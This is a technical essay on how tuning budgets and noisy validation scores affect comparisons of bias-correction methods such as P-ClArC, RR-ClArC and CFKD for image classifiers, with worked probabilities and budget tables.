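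For P-ClArC, the missing experiment may need no new training. If Delzer and Bender kept the validation and test scores of every configuration in their grid, they could draw random subsets of 1, 5, 20 or 100 configurations, select the best in each by validation AGA and average the test AGA of those selected. Using the test score of the selected configuration would also remove the assumption of noise-free selection. The same method works for RR-ClArC. For CFKD, someone would first have to run a few dozen configurations, preferably starting with Squares.

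### Best when tuned and best at a given budget

Even so, one could argue that a method which needs a hundred trials deserves to lose. Users have to tune it too, so being hard to tune is a real defect. Lucic and colleagues take this view of GANs. They agree that variants with fewer hyperparameters have an advantage in a search of fixed length, but consider this fair because practitioners face the same difficulty.

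The objection is right about which method is best at a given budget. Someone with time for five trials should choose A over B, because a short search will probably miss B's excellent configurations. But this argument supports comparing the methods at equal budgets, not giving A a hundred trials and B one, since a user who can run a hundred trials could run them on B.

Researchers deciding which idea to develop also need to know which method is best when tuned, because tuning can become easier. Suppose a few groups work with B and learn to avoid its bad settings, so that the scores from the remaining settings have a mean of 78 and a spread of 2. B then beats A from the first trial. If B had been ranked low for being hard to tune, those groups might never have tried it. Melis and colleagues suggest warning users in a better way, by stating openly when a model has many new settings or works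 only in a narrow range of them.

How much tuning can be reduced depends on whether good settings carry over to new data. Good settings for RR-ClArC often do not, so each new user would have to repeat the search, and the objection applies fully. The objection is weaker for CFKD because its default settings usually worked, at least on these datasets.

A user with a small budget can also try several methods at their defaults instead of tuning one. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) reports that the two strategies work about equally well for optimizers, based on fifteen optimizers and eight tasks. The first strategy should also work for correction methods with sound defaults, but not for RR-ClArC.

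The ranking at a given budget also depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or computing time. In the 2026 comparison, CFKD won on most datasets with only a few configurations tried, so it ranks well by trials. The order may be different by computing time, because one batch of counterfactuals could take longer than the whole P-ClArC grid. A user with one afternoon could search P-ClArC thoroughly but might not finish one run of CFKD. With two days, and a teacher and diffusion model already available, the user could probably run both, and Delzer and Bender's averages, which favour CFKD, would then be a reasonable guide.

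## Choosing settings when few validation images reveal the bias

Extra trials help only if the selection score separates good configurations from bad ones. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, this separation depends on two or four validation images. A model that still relies on the confounder can classify all of them correctly by luck, and this becomes more likely as a researcher tries more configurations. A long search can therefore end with a worse model than a short search would.

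### How much one image counts

In the symmetric datasets, the validation groups have 98, 98, 2 and 2 images, and each group's accuracy contributes a quarter of AGA. One minority image is half of its group, so classifying it correctly rather than incorrectly raises AGA by 50/4 = 12.5 points. One majority image changes AGA by only about 0.26 points, so one minority image counts as much as 49 majority images.

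Suppose a model classifies 70% of all minority images correctly. Its validation AGA then has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3)/4, or 11.5 points, from the random draw of the four validation images. For comparison, CFKD's average lead over RR-ClArC is 5.1 points.

On symmetric Camelyon17, one uncorrected student classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. The validation set had only two images from each minority group. The student misclassified both images in one of these groups and classified both in the other correctly, so its validation AGA was 75.0%, compared with a test AGA of 55.3%.

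### A lucky model in a large grid

Suppose a correction has mostly failed, and the model still gets only 30% of minority images right. The probability that it classifies all four validation images correctly is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If *n* such configurations succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one gets all four right is

1 − (1 − 0.0081)ⁿ

The asymmetric datasets have one minority group and therefore only two such images, which makes a lucky result much more common.

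| Biased configurations tried | All four images right (symmetric) | Both images right (asymmetric) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5, as many as the weight decays tried for Group DRO | 4% | 38% |
| 156, the full P-ClArC grid | 72% | over 99.9% |

A good model can also score badly by chance. If it gets 80% of minority images right, it has only a 41% chance of classifying all four correctly. Suppose a grid contains one such model, the others get 30% right, and all do equally well on the majority images. A researcher who breaks ties at random picks the good model 81% of the time from five configurations, but only 24% of the time from 156.

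This result depends on the extra configurations being bad. If one in five configurations is good in each grid, the researcher picks a good one about 81% of the time from the grid of five and 93% of the time from the grid of 156. A larger search is therefore risky mainly when it adds many poor configurations for each good one. A grid that covers every layer and eight powers of ten for λ plausibly does this, because few of those combinations are likely to suit a given dataset.

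### When configurations make the same mistakes

The 72% figure assumes that the configurations are independent, but those in a grid all correct the same student and are evaluated on the same four images. Neighbouring values of λ may produce almost identical networks. If all 156 biased configurations gave the same answers, they would count as one, and the probability of a lucky result would be 0.8% again. If they behaved like 20 independent configurations, it would be 15%.

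The expected number of lucky configurations is 156 × 0.0081, or about 1.3, with or without correlation. Correlation concentrates them in fewer searches, so a researcher is misled less often, but when it happens, many biased configurations reach the top of the list together. High scores from several similar configurations are therefore little reassurance.

The images can cause this. The watermark's opacity varies continuously, so an unsmiling face with a watermark just above the cut-off counts as "bold" although it looks much like a "faint" one, and even a biased model may classify it correctly. If all four validation images are this easy, nearly every configuration passes, and the split matters more than the size of the search. Delzer and Bender do not report how strongly their configurations were correlated, so the probability for their grids could be anywhere between the two extremes.

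### Where validation and test disagreed

Delzer and Bender checked how well validation AGA had guided their choices. For P-ClArC, they found the configuration with the highest validation AGA at each layer and looked at its test AGA. On both versions of Squares, the two scores peaked at layer 1. On asymmetric Blond, validation AGA peaked at layer 1 but test AGA peaked at layer 6. Their selection rule therefore led them to choose layer 1, which raised the student's test AGA only from 76.2% to 77.1%. On symmetric Blond, layer 1 was the worst choice and left the student worse than before.

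Their explanation is that two images can represent a group of plain squares fairly well, but not a group as varied as blond men. Validation AGA also overestimated test AGA throughout, as one would expect when settings are chosen to maximise validation AGA.

The problem persists on Follicles, where the groups are larger. The selected P-ClArC configuration reached a test AGA of 76.6%, while the same configuration with a pattern CAV would have reached 81.1%. The smallest group has 24 images outside the training set. If validation and test share them equally, one image moves AGA by about two points in either set. The test score is then about as noisy as the validation score, so some of the 4.5-point gap may be due to chance.

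For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender listed the 20 configurations with the highest validation AGA on three datasets and compared their test scores.

| Dataset | Labels | Agreement within the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | True | Both scores follow the same trend |
| Squares, symmetric | SpRAy | The top configuration is also the best on the test images |
| Smiling, symmetric | True | The top configuration does well on the test images |
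| Smiling, symmetric | SpRAy | Test scores vary widely and validation scores do not reflect it |
| Follicles | True | Weak, with some configurations below the student, but the top one is the best |
| Follicles | SpRAy | None |

With true labels, the selection worked in all three cases, though only narrowly for Follicles. These lists also understate how useful validation AGA is, because they contain only configurations with similarly high scores, whose order is largely due to chance. The same score may still separate the top 20 from hundreds of useless configurations.

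With SpRAy labels on the smile data, the selected configuration reached 57.0%. The twelfth configuration on the list would have roughly matched the best result with true labels, so RR-ClArC had produced a good correction despite the wrong labels in its training data. Delzer and Bender attribute the poor selection to wrong labels in the validation set.

SpRAy's published error rates show how such labels can hide a bias. Of the unsmiling faces that SpRAy placed in the bold-watermark group, 80% actually had a faint watermark, so a classifier that uses only the watermark gets them right. Over all 1,000 training and validation images, this classifier's accuracy in the four SpRAy groups would be 99.1%, 80.0%, 41.7% and 99.4%. Its AGA would therefore be 80%, although its true AGA is 50%. The wrong labels raise the scores of biased models in particular, and trying more configurations cannot correct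 for that.

### Whether small search spaces helped Group DRO and DFR

Delzer and Bender believe that Group DRO and DFR were largely unaffected by this problem because these methods had so few configurations, which left fewer chances to fit the minority images by coincidence. They think this probably helped make Group DRO's results so consistent.

The chance example supports this view, but Group DRO's long search over epochs complicates it. The networks from a run of 1,000 epochs are similar, so choosing among them probably amounts to far fewer than 1,000 independent tries, but more than one.

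As a rough check, the table gives the mean absolute change in each method's test AGA when SpRAy labels replaced the true ones, averaged over the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy labels.

| Method | Configurations | Average change in test AGA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 5 | 3.2 points |
| DFR | 1 | 3.9 points |
| P-ClArC | Up to 156 | 3.9 points |
| RR-ClArC | Up to 2,808 | 6.5 points |

RR-ClArC, which had the largest search, was the least stable. But P-ClArC changed no more than DFR, which had a single configuration. Search size therefore explains only part of the instability, and RR-ClArC's sensitivity to small changes in its settings probably contributes too. The new labels also affected training, so the table does not isolate the effect of selection.

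A small search space protects against picking a model that scored well by chance, but if the space contains no good configuration, tuning will not find one even with a perfect selection score.

### Overfitting the selection score

Statisticians knew of this problem long before anyone applied it to model correction. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, split the error of a selection score into two parts:

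E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + Var(g)

*G* is a configuration's true performance and *g* is its score on a limited sample. The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the score is off on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the score depends on the particular sample. A score that is ten points too high for every configuration is badly biased but still ranks the best one first, whereas variance can change the order. Cawley and Talbot therefore argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias. With two images per minority group, validation AGA has little bias for a configuration fixed in advance, but very high variance.

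They demonstrated the effect on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each. An optimiser adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, which is computed by using each part of the data once for validation. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the average true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further changes only fitted peculiarities of the sample.

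They then compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one setting for how quickly the similarity between two samples falls with distance, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets and the flexible version on only one, even though the flexible version includes the simple one as a special case and so could not do worse with perfect tuning.

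On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training samples, the flexible version had a better selection score than the simple one but a higher error rate (22.8% versus 16.7%). Similarly, the argument that a fully tuned Adam cannot perform worse than momentum holds only when the selection score is reliable enough to find the right settings.

### How often overtuning happens

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the problem in existing tuning records. At any point in a search, the researcher has a current favourite, the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the amount by which the final favourite's true performance falls short of the best earlier favourite's. In terms of accuracy:

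overtuning = A(best favourite so far) − A(final favourite)

relative overtuning = overtuning / (A(best favourite so far) − A(default))

For example, suppose the default configuration has a test AGA of 70%, one selected later in the search reaches 80%, and the final one has 77%. The overtuning is 3 points and the relative overtuning is 3/10, so the search lost 30% of the improvement it had made. A relative overtuning above 1 means the final configuration is worse than the default, which Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning.

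A reanalysis of seven large collections of tuning runs with both validation and test scores found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, relative overtuning below 0.1 in 70%, and severe overtuning in about 10%. These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which none of the settings that led on validation during the search improved test performance over the default by more than 0.001, because relative overtuning is then undefined or unstable. Some of the excluded runs had a default that tested best among those settings, so searching further could only do harm. The 10% therefore does not cover every harmful search.

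The rates varied a great deal. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs, and more than 15% were severe. Schneider and colleagues examined one of those two in detail, with searches of up to 500 configurations on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 observations:

- The odds of overtuning rose with the number of configurations and then levelled off.
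- Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds.
- Repeated cross-validation reduced the odds by about 38% compared with a single validation split.
- Replacing a simple linear model with CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, multiplied the odds by five.

None of these runs involved correcting a biased classifier, so the 10% is not an estimate for P-ClArC or RR-ClArC. Conditions in the 2026 comparison were probably worse. With 500 observations, a single split left 100 for validation, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 100 observations has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The corresponding standard deviation for AGA in the symmetric datasets is 11.5 points. With SpRAy labels on Follicles, RR-ClArC's search ended 3.7 points below the uncorrected student, so it did worse than the default if the student counts as the default.

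*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overtuning may become visible only after many configurations, and that researchers have not agreed on a remedy. One suggestion it mentions is using a different split for each configuration. Schneider and colleagues found that this helped in some settings but slightly increased overtuning overall, and that stopping a search early had only a small effect. Reserving extra images for the final choice can backfire because it leaves less data for everything else.

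Cross-validation looks more promising for model correction. Each minority group has ten images in the training and validation sets together, and five-fold cross-validation would use all ten for scoring. One image would then move AGA by 2.5 points instead of 12.5. But most students have memorised their training images, so scoring them on those images would reveal little. A researcher would have to train five students, each with a different fifth of the data held out, and run every configuration on all five. For P-ClArC's full grid, this would take 13 to 26 hours per dataset version. CFKD would also need new counterfactuals for each student and new diffusion models trained without the held-out images.

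### What different selection scores require

The number of images is one limit on a selection score, and the information that comes with them is another.

| Selection score | Information it needs | Can all five methods use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation AGA | Group labels for validation images | Yes, but CFKD then loses the advantage of needing no group labels |
| Validation WGA | The same | Yes, with the same drawback |
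| Worst-class accuracy | Class labels only | Yes |
| Feedback accuracy | A teacher, an explainer and validation images | In principle, at a high computing cost |
| Accuracy on test-like data | Additional images in which class and confounder are unrelated | Yes, if someone can collect them |

WGA needs the same labels as AGA but is even coarser here. A minority group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so many configurations tie. Delzer and Bender also tried selecting by the average loss over the groups, which changes smoothly with the model's confidence. This made no substantial difference in preliminary comparisons, probably because the loss still depends on the same few images.

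Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies. It doesn't require group labels, which are often missing, and LaBonte and colleagues warn that tuning with them may be unrealistic. But it cannot reveal the bias in the symmetric smile data. A classifier that uses only the watermark gets 98% in both classes, while a corrected model with 95% accuracy on majority images and 80% on minority images gets only 94.7%. Choosing by worst-class accuracy would therefore favour the biased classifier.

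In the asymmetric version, half of the unsmiling faces have a bold watermark, so a classifier that relied only on the watermark would have lower accuracy in at least one class. Partial reliance could still go undetected. A classifier that labels every face with a bold watermark "not smiling" and judges the rest by the mouth could be 100% accurate in one class and 98% accurate in the other.

Bender and colleagues compute feedback accuracy from counterfactuals of all validation images, so it avoids the shortage of minority images. With one counterfactual for each of the 200 images, a feedback accuracy of 70% has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points if the judgements are independent. Its variance is therefore much lower than AGA's. Its estimation bias could be larger, because feedback accuracy is only indirectly related to accuracy on real images, and more images cannot correct a teacher's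 systematic errors.

Test-like validation data would make selection much easier. With 50 images in each of the four groups, one image moves AGA by only 0.5 points, and because the groups are equal in size, plain accuracy equals AGA and needs no group labels. Delzer and Bender note that earlier evaluations, including the original one of Group DRO, often had validation sets with plenty of minority images. They avoided such sets because they make tuning artificially easy and overstate how well a method would work in practice. Such data can still show how good each method could be with well-chosen settings, provided the images are separate from the final test set.

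### Why equal trial counts would not be enough

If P-ClArC and CFKD each got 20 trials, CFKD would benefit more because the score used to choose among its trials is more informative. Delzer and Bender would judge each CFKD trial by hundreds of counterfactuals and an oracle trained on balanced data, but they would judge each P-ClArC trial by AGA, which depends on at most four minority images in most datasets.

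The expected-best formula can be extended to show by how much. Suppose the true scores of the configurations have a standard deviation of σ and the selection score adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of τ. The expected true score of the selected configuration is then

μ + σ · mₙ · ρ, with ρ = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

The factor ρ is the correlation between the selection score and the true score. The table uses method B from the earlier example, with a spread of σ = 5.

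| Noise in the selection score (τ) | ρ | Expected gain from 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.3 points |
| 3.2 points | 0.84 | 7.9 points |
| 11.5 points | 0.40 | 3.7 points |

With the noisiest score, a researcher would need more than 10,000 trials to gain 7.9 points. The comparison favours CFKD because it assumes that feedback accuracy changes point for point with AGA, which nobody has shown. Still, a fair comparison has to give each method the same information for choosing settings, as well as the same number of trials.

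A comparison could select every method's configuration, including CFKD's, by validation AGA. This requires only the corrected networks' predictions, and it would show how much of CFKD's lead depends on selecting its configuration with its own score. CFKD would also be subject to the same luck in selection as the other methods.

The opposite approach, using feedback accuracy for every method, would require a lot of computation. Even with one counterfactual per validation image, the 156 P-ClArC configurations would need 31,200 counterfactuals, and each corrected network would need its own surrogate.

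A compromise that takes less work is to generate counterfactuals of the validation images once, from the uncorrected student. The teacher picks out the false counterfactuals, which keep their original class but have a changed confounder, and these serve as additional minority images for scoring all methods. CFKD might still have an advantage because it trains on images from the same explainer, but the teacher's knowledge would inform the choice of settings for every method.

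### Grid search against default settings

The grid searches gave P-ClArC and RR-ClArC more chances to find a good configuration, but also more chances to select one that scored well on the few minority validation images by luck. The searches therefore may not have helped them, and an equal search would not necessarily have widened CFKD's lead. CFKD's defaults avoided most of this selection noise and had already worked on some of the same datasets, though they may have been wrong for asymmetric Camelyon17. CFKD's choice of epoch also relied on a teacher with more information than the few minority images could provide.

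These effects work in different directions, and nobody has measured their sizes. The direction of the bias in a comparison between a grid search and default settings is therefore unknown, and a reader cannot correct the published gap for it.

Delzer and Bender could estimate part of the effect from their existing runs by fixing one P-ClArC configuration in advance for all datasets and comparing its test AGA with that of the selected configurations. The pattern CAV would be a natural choice because they usually found it better. On Follicles, using the pattern CAV at the selected layer would have beaten the full grid search by 4.5 points.

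## Setting a fair budget when a full search is impossible

A full grid search of CFKD's settings would take centuries of GPU time, so anyone who compares CFKD with methods that need less computation needs a rule for how much tuning each one gets. Every such rule equalises only one resource. The choice of rule depends on what the intended users lack, such as computing time, expert time or experience with the method. Random sampling and early stopping let the same budget cover more combinations of settings. Two explainers published in 2026 are fast enough for a real search, but they have new settings of their own.

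### Five budget rules

| Rule | Question it answers | Whom it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | Which method is best after *n* attempts? | Methods with expensive trials | One trial can use a thousand times the compute of another |
| Equal computing time | Which method is best by a deadline? | Methods with cheap trials | A slow method may not finish a single trial |
| Equal labels and judgements | Which method makes the best use of an expert's time? | Methods that need much compute but few answers | Some answers are harder to give than others |
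| Defaults for all | What does a user get without tuning? | Methods developed on similar data | Some methods have no meaningful default |
| Tuned on one dataset, then frozen | How well do settings carry over? | Methods with stable settings | The result depends on the dataset used for tuning |

Giving each method the same number of trials can result in very different compute times. Zeid and Bender measured SCE at 32.4 seconds per counterfactual on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, a CFKD trial with 4,000 counterfactuals takes 36 hours. Twenty trials each would take 30 days for CFKD and at most 40 minutes for P-ClArC. Trials of the same method can also differ in length. SCE stops as soon as the decision flips, so a configuration with small steps usually takes longer.

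Under an **equal computing-time budget** of 24 hours per method, P-ClArC could run its whole grid at least four times, but CFKD could not finish one trial. Any limit below 36 hours excludes CFKD. The organiser also has to decide how to count the time spent training the diffusion model, which happens once per dataset. All of that time counts towards a single classifier if a hospital corrects only one, but a laboratory that corrects ten on the same data spends a tenth of it on each.

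**Equal labels and judgements.** The three methods that use group labels need about 1,000 of them for the smile data, while one CFKD trial needs 4,000 judgements. At the five seconds per answer assumed earlier, the labels would take 1.4 hours and the judgements 5.6. Limiting CFKD to one counterfactual per image would equalise the number of answers, but the questions would still differ, because anyone can judge whether a mouth has changed, whereas people can label watermarks only after someone has discovered them. Using an oracle appears to remove the work of judging, but its balanced training data also needed labels.

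Running every method with its default hyperparameters suits readers who will use a method as published. It puts RR-ClArC at a disadvantage, because a λ that works on one dataset can fail on another.

Results for DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), a newer explainer, show how much depends on the tuning dataset when hyperparameters are tuned once and then frozen. To edit an image, DiDAE must first convert it into a code from which its generator can reproduce the image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, DDIM and DDPM inversion. The table gives the gain, which is the share of the student's errors that CFKD removed.

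| Dataset | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 88.6% | 79.2% |
| Blond | 21.3% | 32.7% |

A researcher who tuned on Squares and froze the result would choose DDIM and lose 11.4 points on Blond, while one who tuned on Blond would choose DDPM and lose 9.4 points on Squares. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. A fairer version of the rule tunes on each dataset in turn and averages the results on the others.

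All five rules also require agreed search ranges. Teja S and colleagues proposed treating these ranges as part of the method. An organiser could do this by asking developers to state their ranges before seeing the datasets, then drawing the same number of configurations for every method.

Alternatively, the organiser could require each method to choose its own settings and count all the time spent choosing them. DiDAE already sets its step size this way, by measuring how strongly each feature varies in the validation images and moving to the end of that range. Fixed step sizes either barely changed the image or produced unrealistic faces.

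For a comparison that includes CFKD, giving each method equal computing time is probably the best main rule, provided the limit allows at least two full CFKD trials. A separate limit should apply to human answers. The organiser can also report each method's result with default settings, which requires only one trial per method and shows how much the search added.

### How many random draws are enough

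Suppose a researcher draws configurations independently from the stated ranges and wants at least one from the best 5% of that distribution. A single draw misses the best 5% with probability 0.95, so *n* draws all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be 0.05 or less:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The researcher therefore needs 59 draws. This number does not depend on how many settings a configuration has, because "the best 5%" is a share of the probability.

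This guarantee is limited because the best 5% of configurations may still be bad. If only 1% of RR-ClArC's configurations remove the bias, 59 draws have a 45% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires 299 draws. If the search ranges exclude every good value, no number of draws will help. The formula also doesn't account for the difficulty of recognising a good configuration when there are two validation images per minority group.

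Random search works best when only a few settings matter. The earlier grid for SCE has ten settings with three values each. If only three of those settings matter and each has one right value, one configuration in 27 is good, and 80 random draws have a 95% chance of finding one. The full grid of 59,049 configurations tests each of the 27 relevant combinations 2,187 times. If all ten settings had to be right, only one configuration in the grid would be good, and a small random search would almost certainly miss it.

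Independent draws also tend to clump. RR-ClArC's λ spans eight orders of magnitude. If a researcher draws eight exponents at random, on average 2.7 of the eight intervals between neighbouring powers of ten get no draw. Quasi-random search avoids this by using a sequence that fills the range evenly. The simplest such sequence repeatedly halves the gaps, and its first eight points put one value of λ in each interval.

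The advantage of quasi-random search shrinks as the number of settings grows, because a few dozen points cannot cover ten dimensions evenly. Its points are also not independent, so the figure of 59 is only a guide. But it needs no extra trials, so it is a sensible choice for RR-ClArC.

### Stopping weak trials early

A staged search gives every configuration a short trial and continues only the best ones. For RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, whereas Dreyer and colleagues had always trained for ten. A natural first stage is therefore ten epochs:

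| Stage | Configurations | Trained up to | Additional epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 epochs | 600 |
| 2 | Best 20 | 50 epochs | 800 |
| 3 | Best 5 | 200 epochs | 750 |

The total is 2,150 epochs instead of 12,000. At the earlier estimate of 5.5 to 10 seconds per epoch, the search takes 3 to 6 hours instead of 18 to 33.

The first cut may remove a good configuration that starts slowly. Group DRO typically reached its best validation score after several hundred epochs, so its score after ten would be a poor predictor of its final quality. If validation AGA depends on four minority images, the first cut may also remove good configurations by chance, so stage 1 should keep a third of the configurations instead of only the top two or three.

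Retraining takes little time in CFKD, so stopping it early saves almost nothing. The researcher should instead generate counterfactuals for a small set of images from both classes and drop explainer configurations that fail on them. With 20 images, the share of flipped decisions has a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish a configuration that flips 2% from one that flips 90%, but not to rank two that flip 85% and 90%. Using the same 20 images for every configuration makes the comparison more precise.

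In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues give an example of the errors a low-compute first stage can make. They wanted to know which visual features a classifier used to tell fireboats from lifeboats. First they counted how often changing a feature would flip the prediction of a simplified copy of the classifier. Then they generated the images, ran the real classifier and checked that the intended feature had changed.

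The feature automatically named "hertfordshire" had 309 flips in the quick test, the second-highest number, but only four of them passed the full check. The feature for water jets ranked first in both, with 444 flips in the quick test and 92 after the full check. The quick test would have ranked the right feature first here but a poor one second, so a first stage should pass several candidates on to a better test.

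### Whether cheap scores predict a good correction

Screening works only if the cheap score is related to the accuracy of the corrected model. In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues give both for six explainers: ACE, DiME, FastDiME, SCE, DiDAE and DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder that has only one direction of change per classifier. Four of their scores are candidates for screening:

- **Transferable flips** are the share of images whose counterfactual flips both the classifier and a separately trained copy.
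- **Transfer rate** is the share of flips in the original classifier that also flip the copy.
- **Diversity** measures how much two counterfactuals of the same image differ in what they change.
- **Sparsity** is high when a counterfactual changes few features.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the gain from CFKD, calculated from the published averages. A value of 1 means the score and the gain rank the explainers in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

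| Score | Squares | Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable flips | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Transfer rate | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Diversity | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Sparsity | 0.43 | 0.60 | −0.37 |

With only six explainers, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for transferable flips on Squares does. DAE somewhat inflates the Squares correlations because it flipped no decisions there and so received zero on every score. No score is a dependable guide on the real images.

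Zeid and Bender's results are even less encouraging. On Blond, DiME had the lowest share of transferable flips of any explainer (19.5% of its counterfactuals) but the highest gain (21.7%). SCE had 86.5% transferable flips and a gain of 15.0%. In the DiDAE paper, SCE had the higher gain, at 23.4% compared with 16.0% for DiME. If the gain varies this much between studies, a few single runs cannot show that any score predicts it.

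These comparisons are between different explainers, while someone tuning SCE chooses between settings of the same explainer. There is less evidence about that choice, but it is slightly better. In the inversion experiment, the option with the highest gain also had the highest plain share of flipped decisions on both Squares and Blond. Choosing by sparsity would have led to the wrong option both times. Choosing by transfer rate would have led to the right option on Squares, but on Blond it would have narrowly favored a third option, a different generator, which had the lowest gain.

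These scores can mislead because a change that means nothing to a person may fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a change flips the predictions of both the classifier and its copy, so it counts as a transferable flip, but retraining on it teaches the student nothing useful. SCE painted masks and textures onto some faces, which Bender and colleagues think explains its high scores on Blond.

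Realism is also a doubtful guide. The usual measures compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones, so they are weak evidence about any single counterfactual. Bender and colleagues argued in the SCE paper that a crude image that clearly shows the watermark changing is more useful than a perfect one that hides what the classifier uses. None of the studies discussed here tests whether realism predicts gain.

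Feedback accuracy has a different problem. CFKD discards true counterfactuals, so an explainer that changed only the mouth would have a feedback accuracy of 100% but supply no training images. A low feedback accuracy may therefore be a good sign when choosing explainer settings for an uncorrected student. It is probably more useful to count the false counterfactuals that flip the decision and look plausible to the teacher, though nobody has tested whether this count predicts gain.

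### A worked budget for one dataset

The following plan covers one dataset version like the symmetric smile data, with 1,000 images and one student. It gives P-ClArC its full grid, RR-ClArC the staged search above and Group DRO its five weight decays. CFKD gets 59 random SCE configurations plus the default, in three stages:

1. Generate one counterfactual for each of 20 images with all 60 configurations, which makes 1,200. Keep the six with the most transferable flips.
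2. Generate 100 counterfactuals with each of the six, which makes 600. The teacher judges them, and the two configurations with the most useful false counterfactuals continue.
3. Run both in full. Each needs 4,000 counterfactuals for retraining and 200 to measure the final feedback accuracy, which makes 8,400 in total.

At 32.4 seconds each, the 10,200 counterfactuals take 10.8, 5.4 and 75.6 hours in the three stages. The teacher judges 9,000 of them.

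| Method | Configurations | GPU-hours | Human answers | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | 148 | 2.5 to 5 | 1,000 group labels | Measured: 1 to 2 minutes per run |
| RR-ClArC | 60, staged | 3 to 6 | The same labels | Assumed: 5 seconds per ordinary epoch. Measured: 10% to 100% extra |
| Group DRO | 5 | Up to 10 | The same labels | Measured: at most 2 hours per run |
| CFKD, search | 60, staged | 92 | 9,000 judgements | Measured: SCE's speed on an H100 |
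| CFKD, set-up | None | 26 | None | Assumed: 24 hours for the diffusion model, 1 hour for each of two surrogates |

The group labels take about 1.4 hours and the judgements 12.5, again assuming five seconds per label or judgement. One of the two surrogates guides SCE, and the other tests whether flips transfer. The plan keeps both fixed, because varying the surrogate's training would require a new surrogate for each variant. The plan also fixes the number of training epochs in CFKD, since checking feedback accuracy after every epoch would add thousands of counterfactuals.

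The GPU-hours come from different machines, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. In the DiDAE paper, SCE generates about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on an A100, an older GPU. At that rate, CFKD's search would take roughly 140 hours instead of 92. GPU-hours also don't measure memory use. Zeid and Bender measured a peak of 53 gigabytes for SCE, more than many GPUs have.

If all methods had equal computing time, each of the others would also get 118 hours. In that time, P-ClArC could run its grid more than 20 times, and RR-ClArC could complete at least 200 full-length runs. Trying more configurations would mostly increase the chance of picking one that scored well by luck. The spare time is better spent repeating the search with several students and different validation images.

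CFKD still gets only two complete trials. Two configurations drawn at random have about a 10% chance of including one of the best 5%, so the search's success depends almost entirely on whether the first two stages discard the right configurations. Because the evidence for low-compute scores is weak, the default configuration should reach stage 3 regardless of its screening results.

The easiest way to shrink the search is to generate fewer counterfactuals per image. Delzer and Bender generated four per image. In the DiDAE paper, SCE had a budget of 1,000 counterfactuals for retraining instead of 4,000, and CFKD's gain on Squares averaged 90.6% over four runs. Delzer and Bender's result on symmetric Squares corresponds to a gain of 88.8%. The student models differed, and real images may need more variety, but one counterfactual per image was evidently enough on simple data. Generating one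 per image in stage 3 would reduce the search to 38 GPU-hours and 3,000 judgements.

### What faster explainers change

DiDAE is fast because it does not search for each counterfactual. It starts with a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers *z*. A dictionary contains directions in that space, ideally one for each feature, such as hair colour. To change feature *k*, DiDAE calculates

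z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) vₖ

where *vₖ* is the direction, *cₖ* is the image's current value for the feature and *c′ₖ* is the lowest or highest value found in the validation images. A generator then turns *z′* back into a picture. SCE-LITE-HQ, the lighter successor to SCE, still searches step by step but uses a shortcut to calculate the gradient.

The table shows how long 4,000 counterfactuals would take at the speeds in the DiDAE paper, all measured on one A100.

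| Explainer | Squares | Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 56 hours | 56 hours | 56 hours |
| FastDiME | 28 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| DiDAE | 84 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 3.2 hours |

The reported speed-up of up to 2,000 times applies to Squares, whose images are only 64 pixels wide. On Camelyon17, DiDAE is about 17 times as fast as SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. Zeid and Bender found that SCE-LITE-HQ took 0.66 seconds per counterfactual on Blond, which made it 49 times as fast as SCE on the same H100 GPU.

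The two papers' speeds should not be combined in one ranking because they were measured differently. Bender and colleagues used the largest batch that fitted into memory and divided its size by the elapsed time, while Zeid and Bender timed 40 images and averaged three runs. FastDiME took 1.76 seconds per image in Zeid and Bender's test but only about 0.7 in Bender and colleagues' test, even though the latter used an older GPU, the A100. Batch size probably explains much of this difference.

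The speeds reported in both papers exclude one-off setup work. DiDAE's generator is about as large as the diffusion model SCE needs, so training it saves nothing. SCE-LITE-HQ avoids training a generator but still needs a smoothed surrogate of each classifier.

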